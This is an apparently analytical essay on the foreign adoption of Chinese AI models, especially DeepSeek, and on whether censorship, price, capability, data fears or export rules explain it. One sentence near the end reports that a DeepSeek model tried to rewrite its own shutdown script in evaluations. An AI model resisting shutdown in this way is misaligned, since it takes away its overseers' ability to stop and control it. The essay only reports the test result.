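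The commission's staff included compressed copies and combinations of existing models in the count of 100,000 derivatives, along with models that had new training, so the number of separate products is smaller. The most popular download of late 2025 was a video-captioning model that ByteDance built from an Alibaba model. Much of the Chinese success on Hugging Face thus belongs to companies other than DeepSeek, and some of it has little to do with chatbots.

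Download counts also do not show where the downloaders live. They include developers in China, whose reasons for choosing a Chinese model may differ from those of developers in Germany or Brazil. The counts are evidence of China's place among open-weight models, but weaker evidence of how foreigners regard China.

### Traffic on OpenRouter

OpenRouter lets developers use many companies' models through one account. It measures traffic in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes, so its figures reflect actual use more closely than download counts.

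OpenRouter handled 188 trillion tokens in the week ending 25 October 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. A new version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash came first with 33.6 trillion, or 18 per cent of the total, and an earlier version came second. Among the nine most-used models, the Chinese ones handled 93.54 trillion tokens, about half of the total, and the American ones handled 22.5 trillion, or 12 per cent. Chinese models had led for 26 weeks in a row.

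A year earlier, DeepSeek's V3.1 received 97.5 million queries on OpenRouter in its first four weeks, about 25 per cent more than an American open-weight model received in its first month, according to a CAISI finding reported by TechRepublic.

OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Its figures exclude use through apps, private copies of models, and the big cloud platforms, as well as use by companies that buy directly from a model's developer. A company that uses only Claude, for example, can sign a contract with Anthropic. Longpre and colleagues decided not to rely on OpenRouter's figures because its selection of models and its customers are limited, and because it attracts traffic for models that are hard to reach elsewhere.

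Token counts are also a poor measure of spending. Yicai Global notes that non-Chinese models still lead clearly in spending on OpenRouter, which price differences can help explain. Luong gives an average price of $1.20 per million tokens for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and $4.81 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in January 2026. At those prices, the Chinese models' 93.54 trillion tokens would cost about $112 million and the American models' 22.5 trillion about $108 million, nearly the same despite the fourfold difference in tokens. The most expensive American models cost much more than GPT-5.2 did, which could put American models ahead in spending.

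In classification, where a model sorts requests or documents into categories, Claude Opus 5.5 had the largest share of spending, at 10.3 per cent, and V4.1 Flash was the only Chinese model among the leaders. Customers spend more on American models than on Chinese ones even for some work that censorship hardly affects, such as sorting customer requests, which rarely involves Chinese politics.

### What businesses pay for

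The best available spending data support the article's claim that most large enterprises buy from American providers. Fortune (2026) reports a survey in which Anthropic had about a third of the enterprise market, OpenAI 25 per cent and Google about 20 per cent. The remaining share, roughly 22 per cent, includes other American suppliers, so the Chinese share must be smaller than that.

The survey comes from Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, the company it ranked first. This is a good reason to doubt the order of the top three companies, but a weaker reason to doubt their combined lead over Chinese suppliers. Even if their combined share were 60 per cent instead of 78, the three American companies would still have most of the market.

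It is harder to check whether Chinese models are little used on the big American clouds, because only the cloud companies know how much of their traffic each model handles. Those clouds offer R1, so a company that buys through them may be using a Chinese model. A business that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on rented American machines would also appear in the accounts as a customer of Amazon or Microsoft, and would pay nothing to any Chinese firm.

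Smaller companies seem more willing to use Chinese models. Luong repeats a rough estimate by a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that 80 per cent of American start-ups build on Chinese base models. This is one investor's impression and may reflect the start-ups that seek money from such firms. Some large companies also use Chinese models. Airbnb relies on Qwen for customer service chatbots because the model is cheap and performs about as well as leading American models.

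DeepSeek earns little for such a well-known company. The Information's *Deepseek* reports revenue of about 475 million yuan, or $70.7 million, for the first seven months of 2026. By comparison, Sensor Tower expected people to spend more than $4.2 billion in AI apps in the first half of the year. DeepSeek could still be widely used despite its low revenue, because its app and open-weight models are free.

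DeepSeek's revenue is growing fast, though. The seven-month figure was roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, and the growth came in the same months when, according to the article, its app downloads tumbled. According to Sacra, DeepSeek then raised its prices to 2.3 to 4.5 times their earlier level in late summer 2026 and demand held up, so paying customers evidently valued its models for more than low prices.

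### Use by type of user

The figures below use different measures and dates, so comparisons make sense across a row but not down a column.

| Type of user | DeepSeek | Chinese models as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers in China | 130 million monthly users in May 2026, third among AI apps | Dominant: Doubao had 382 million users and Qwen 167 million |
| Consumers worldwide, with incomplete coverage of China | Under 5% of the AI assistant market in May 2026 | No combined figure, but three American apps had 84% |
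| Consumers in places with limited access to American services | 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia in late 2025 | No combined figure |
| Consumers in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger | 11–14% in late 2025 | No combined figure |
| Developers who download new open-weight models | 9.6% of downloads in the year to August 2025 | 17.1%, against 15.8% for American models |
| Developers who buy through OpenRouter | More than 18% of tokens in late October 2026 | About 50% from the leading models alone, against 12% for their American rivals |
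| Large enterprises | No reliable share; total revenue of $70.7 million from all customers in January–July 2026 | Less than about 22% of the market, on a survey by an Anthropic investor |

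## Whether censorship explains the limits on adoption

Censorship probably deters few developers from using DeepSeek's models for technical work. Its effect on consumers is harder to judge, because better rival products, the early lead of American apps and worries about data would all produce much the same pattern of use as censorship would.

### Where the two positions differ

The East Asia Forum article's argument is strongest for buyers with many alternatives. People who want a chatbot can use several American ones for free, so DeepSeek's low price gives them little reason to put up with missing answers. One reply about Taiwan could embarrass a large company that offers a chatbot to the public, and the company can avoid that risk by paying somewhat more for an American model. Even mild distrust could lead such buyers to choose another model, though according to IANS, the article acknowledges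 that developers often choose Chinese models to save money.

The headline of a March 2026 ChinaFile feature states the opposite conclusion, that censorship is not deterring global adoption. The feature cites Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford University, who predicted in 2023 that censorship would keep Chinese models well below the level of ChatGPT. Baidu's Ernie Bot was refusing questions about Tiananmen and Xinjiang at the time, but within two years of the prediction DeepSeek had released R1. The feature argues that most users judge a model by its performance, and that open weights let them adapt it and keep their data off Chinese servers. Ryan Fedasiuk, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, told the magazine that outside the United States, Chinese AI companies "probably won't be punished for being Chinese".

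Some of the feature's evidence does not bear on whether censorship limits adoption. It reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked six Chinese models among the 20 most intelligent, but that ranking measures quality, not use. It also cites an Andreessen Horowitz count in which 22 of the 50 most used generative AI apps were Chinese and 19 of those had most of their users abroad. That list covers every kind of generative AI app, including ones that have no reason to discuss politics. The feature also calls running DeepSeek locally an effective way around the censorship, which is mostly wrong for the full R1.

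The two articles mostly agree on the facts, because one concentrates on consumers and large enterprises and the other on developers. ChinaFile acknowledges that it is unclear how many American businesses use Chinese models, but cites an estimate by Ramp that only 0.1 per cent subscribe to DeepSeek. At that rate, about 50 of Ramp's 50,000 or so business customers would be paying for it. The investor's estimate that 80 per cent of start-ups use Chinese open models could still be right, since start-ups can download the weights without paying DeepSeek.

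They disagree about the cause, which cannot be determined from total use. Suppose the number of developers using DeepSeek doubled in a year but would have tripled without censorship. Censorship would have kept away a third of the company's potential users, but the figures would show only growth.

Developers may also use Chinese models because they lack a good alternative. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, notes that open-weight models from Meta, Google and Nvidia lag behind Chinese ones on tests of coding and agent tasks. A developer who dislikes the censorship but needs a strong downloadable model might choose a Chinese one anyway. Consumers don't need a downloadable model, so censorship could matter more to their choice even if both groups dislike it equally.

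### What the rival explanations predict

At least seven other causes could limit or shape DeepSeek's use abroad. Each predicts a somewhat different pattern.

| Possible cause | Pattern of use it predicts |
|---|---|
| Censorship | Chinese models lose most ground in work that touches on politics, and the least censored ones do best |
| Fears about data security | Customers avoid DeepSeek's own app and API but use its models on local or American servers |
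| Weaker capability | American models win the hardest work, and their lead in use shrinks when Chinese models improve |
| Head start of American apps | DeepSeek does worst where people already had a chatbot, and other latecomers struggle too |
| Other Chinese models | DeepSeek loses customers while Chinese models as a group do not |
| Cloud contracts | Large companies use whatever their existing cloud supplier offers |
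| Price | Chinese models win simple, high-volume work and lose it when American prices fall |
| Limits on American services | DeepSeek does best where American services are hard to get |

Fears about data security could explain why DeepSeek's app is weak while its models are widely used. The Lowy Institute reports that India planned to run DeepSeek on local servers at a national computing facility to address data concerns. The Czech and South Australian exemptions for local copies reflect the same concern. Censorship explains the contrast less well, because the full R1 keeps its political restrictions on any server. But data security can't be the only obstacle for large companies. Amazon offers R1 without passing customers' data to DeepSeek, so a company with no other objection could use it there.

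A likely objection is that DeepSeek's weaker capability explains the limits on its adoption. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results put it level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were then about two months old. The choice of tests accounts for much of the difference. V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on a public set of graduate-level science questions, close to the 96 per cent scored by OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI has an interest in the outcome, but it committed to its tests before it saw the results.

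CAISI also combined the tests into a single rating, which was 800 for V4 Pro and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. Every 400 points on this scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so the gap of 460 points means:

odds ratio = 10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. This gap matters a great deal to a company automating difficult programming, but very little to one sorting customer emails. That would help explain why Chinese models process so much of the text on OpenRouter while users spend more on American models.

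DeepSeek's price advantage is smaller than its reputation suggests. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability and cost. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, but the results ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. A business with undemanding work could therefore get similar quality from an American supplier without paying much more, even before DeepSeek raised its prices in late summer.

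Other Chinese companies have also caught up with DeepSeek. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. It was about as good as GPT-5.2, then six months old. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, roughly 15 times as much as DeepSeek. Z.ai is subject to the same censorship law, so a customer who switches from DeepSeek to GLM is not avoiding Chinese control of AI.

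The head start of American apps could explain only part of DeepSeek's low share in North America, Europe and South Korea, because Gemini and Claude also launched after ChatGPT and have since won large shares of the market. But Google could promote Gemini through products people already used, an advantage DeepSeek lacks outside China.

Cloud contracts could matter because few companies will buy the machines to run a large model themselves. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Most businesses rent computing power instead, and adding a model from a supplier they already use takes less legal and security work than signing with a new one. This should have helped R1, since the three big American clouds all offered it. The best test would be a cloud company's data on how customers'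 use of models changed after it added a Chinese model on the same terms as the American ones.

Limits on American services explain DeepSeek's high shares in Belarus, Cuba and Russia better than any difference in trust. American restrictions can also affect customers in friendly countries. The US Commerce Department banned Anthropic's Fable 5 model and later reversed the decision. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, argues that the episode did lasting damage to trust among users worldwide. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its model as free of "the risk of export controls". Some customers may therefore accept slanted answers about China to get a model that the US government cannot block.

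### Three tests of the censorship explanation

If censorship drives people away, less censored Chinese models should do better abroad than heavily censored ones. National origin can't explain such a difference, because all the models are Chinese.

The results so far go against the article's view that censorship limits adoption. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English, yet in its first month developers downloaded it only a tenth as often as R1. The comparison favors R1, which was a worldwide news story. CAISI also found Kimi only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, so developers had little reason to switch.

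Traffic on OpenRouter in October 2026 is better evidence. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most used model there, although Ozerov had found that it often refused political questions while its newest Chinese rivals rarely did. Censorship may have reduced its use, but evidently not by enough to keep it from ranking first.

OpenRouter's customers are developers, so this result may not apply to consumers. A consumer test would compare the DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi apps in countries where all three are available, after allowing for advertising and how long each has been on sale. Z.ai's newer models could provide another test. *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, asks how such a small model could match the leading public American ones. If the GLM family stays this capable, and as candid as GLM-5.3 Flash was in Ozerov's test, but still sells poorly in Europe, censorship of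 answers can't be the main reason for the weak sales.

A second prediction is that use should fall after censorship is publicised. Journalists reported R1's refusals within days of its launch, so there is almost no earlier period for comparison. In the following months, app downloads fell every quarter, while downloads of DeepSeek's open-weight models rose steeply. Publicity about censorship reached both groups of users, so it cannot by itself explain why only app downloads fell.

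CAISI's first report on DeepSeek publicised the slant in the models' answers at the end of September 2025, but it did not visibly speed up the decline in app downloads. Business of Apps estimates that downloads fell by 49 per cent from the second quarter to the third, before the report, and by only 10 per cent from the third quarter to the fourth. Quarterly figures could hide a brief dip, however.

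Even a sharp drop would have been hard to interpret, because the same report also described DeepSeek's models as more expensive than American ones and far easier to hijack, as Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* notes. A cleaner test would compare daily downloads in two similar countries before and after a major newspaper in one of them covered DeepSeek's censorship. Researchers could then repeat the comparison for news of a data leak and see which story lost DeepSeek more users.

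The third prediction is that uncensored versions should attract people who avoid the original. Lingua Sinica's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* notes that much of the excitement about DeepSeek rests on the belief that others can train its biases out. Perplexity presumably expected some demand when it released R1 1776, but Naseh and colleagues and the China Media Project tested the model's answers and did not study who used it.

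R1 1776 is a promising case because it has the same size, origin and basic abilities as R1. Researchers could compare how often customers of one cloud company chose each model in spring 2025, before newer models made both outdated. Total use of R1 1776 would not be enough, because many of its users probably liked R1 already and were curious about the new version. The prediction concerns people who had rejected R1, so researchers would also need to ask users what they used before and why.

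### Separating censorship from national origin

None of these three tests fully separates censorship from the other things people associate with a Chinese company. An experiment could separate them by varying each independently.

Suppose an American company makes two versions of a DeepSeek model. It keeps the political restrictions in one and trains the other further to remove as many of them as possible. The company checks that both versions are equally good at ordinary work, then offers them at the same price from the same American servers. The two versions then don't differ in capability, cost or data security.

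The researchers recruit people who choose AI models for their employers and randomly assign them to four groups. Each person chooses between one version of the DeepSeek model and a fixed American rival. Half read a product description emphasising the American company that adapted the model, and half read one emphasising the model's origin at DeepSeek. Both descriptions are true, and the researchers give everyone the full history afterwards. Censorship can only deter buyers who know about it, so every participant also sees how the version on offer answered a set of political questions.

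The invented figures below show the share of each group that picks the DeepSeek model over its rival.

| | Description emphasises DeepSeek | Description emphasises the American company |
|---|---|---|
| Political restrictions kept | 20% | 32% |
| Political restrictions removed | 23% | 35% |

In this example, removing the restrictions raises the share by three percentage points under either description. Emphasising the American company raises it by 12 points whether or not the model is censored, so national origin would matter four times as much as censorship.

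The two causes could also interact. Buyers might tolerate refusals from a model they think of as American but treat the same refusals from DeepSeek as a sign of state control. Removing the restrictions would then help much more in the first column than in the second.

A study would need about 7,000 participants in total to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the three-point difference, but only about 430 to have the same chance of detecting the 12-point difference. A survey of a few hundred managers could therefore easily find that national origin matters and miss a real but small effect of censorship.

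The experiment should also record what each buyer would use the model for. If censorship mattered as much to a company that processes invoices as to a newspaper, buyers would probably be treating it as a sign of other problems, such as unreliable answers or links to the state.

### New limits on supply in late 2026

Between October and December 2026, the Chinese and American governments and DeepSeek each announced rules that could reduce the use of Chinese models abroad. None of these rules concerns how a model answers political questions.

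China's commerce ministry had already called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in the summer to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington. The options went as far as barring public release. On 1 October, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier* that the country's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable.

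On 16 October China's government proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The draft would ban exports of some and require licences for others. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, the ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to stop the misuse of AI that can write malicious software.

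The effect of the proposed export controls would depend on how a customer gets the model. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) explains that the controls would not cover access through an app, a website or an API. They could cover installing a large model on servers abroad if the model contains restricted technology. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and new open-source exports could qualify for automatic licences.

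The draft therefore favours the route that worries foreign governments most, in which users send their data to a Chinese company. A German bank might have to wait for a licence before a Chinese supplier could install its newest model on the bank's computers, while a bank employee could use the supplier's app immediately. If the bank then chose an American model, censorship would not explain the lost sale.

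The ministry took public comments until 15 November, but exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day the draft appeared. In an opinion column in The Straits Times, Catherine Thorbecke describes anxiety that Beijing might cut off models that many start-ups now depend on. She concludes that Beijing is not doing so now but is making clear that it can. The worry could deter customers even if the final rules are mild. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) sees dependence as the purpose of giving the weights away, since Chinese companies can then sell related services.

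The article uses "stability tax" to mean the burden of controlling what models write. The term could be stretched to cover these export controls, which also come from a government that puts security ahead of sales, but a model that answered every political question freely would need the same export licence.

The American rule affects the computing power available to Chinese companies, which could get around earlier limits on chip sales by renting the same chips in other countries' data centres. BIS, the export control bureau of the US Commerce Department, announced the rule in mid-November to prevent this (BIS, 2026). It took effect on 19 November.

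Under the rule, as described in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which adds up the power of all the chips involved, and linked data centres count as one. Anyone already above it has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for many chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

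A Chinese company that loses access to rented chips may take longer to train its next model or have to serve fewer customers through its API. Foreign customers would get slower service, higher prices or models that lag further behind rivals, and some would leave. The rule could also push Chinese companies to release more open weights, because people who download a model supply their own computers. Luong links China's emphasis on open development partly to earlier American chip controls.

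DeepSeek's own policy, published on 3 December, could work in the opposite direction. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers. DeepSeek may release the weights of a model less capable than the strongest existing open-weight model. If a model matches or exceeds that level, release requires further analysis, safeguards and approval. At the highest tier, for models at the world frontier, DeepSeek will publish the weights only with documented evidence that the risk is safely below the company's limits.

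DeepSeek assigns separate tiers for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. A model that is unremarkable at chemistry could still face the strictest conditions because it is good at hacking. When the company considers offering a model for download, it will test the model without the filters used on its own service, since anyone who runs the weights can leave those filters out. In an outside evaluation in November, the research organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the filters and 12 per cent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

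DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, but it now approves hosted services and downloads separately. It could therefore offer its best model only through its app and API. Downloads of its weights might then fall for reasons of safety rather than censorship.

Censorship could, however, matter more in future if a model were available only as a hosted service, because customers could not retrain it and would have to accept its political restrictions or choose another supplier.
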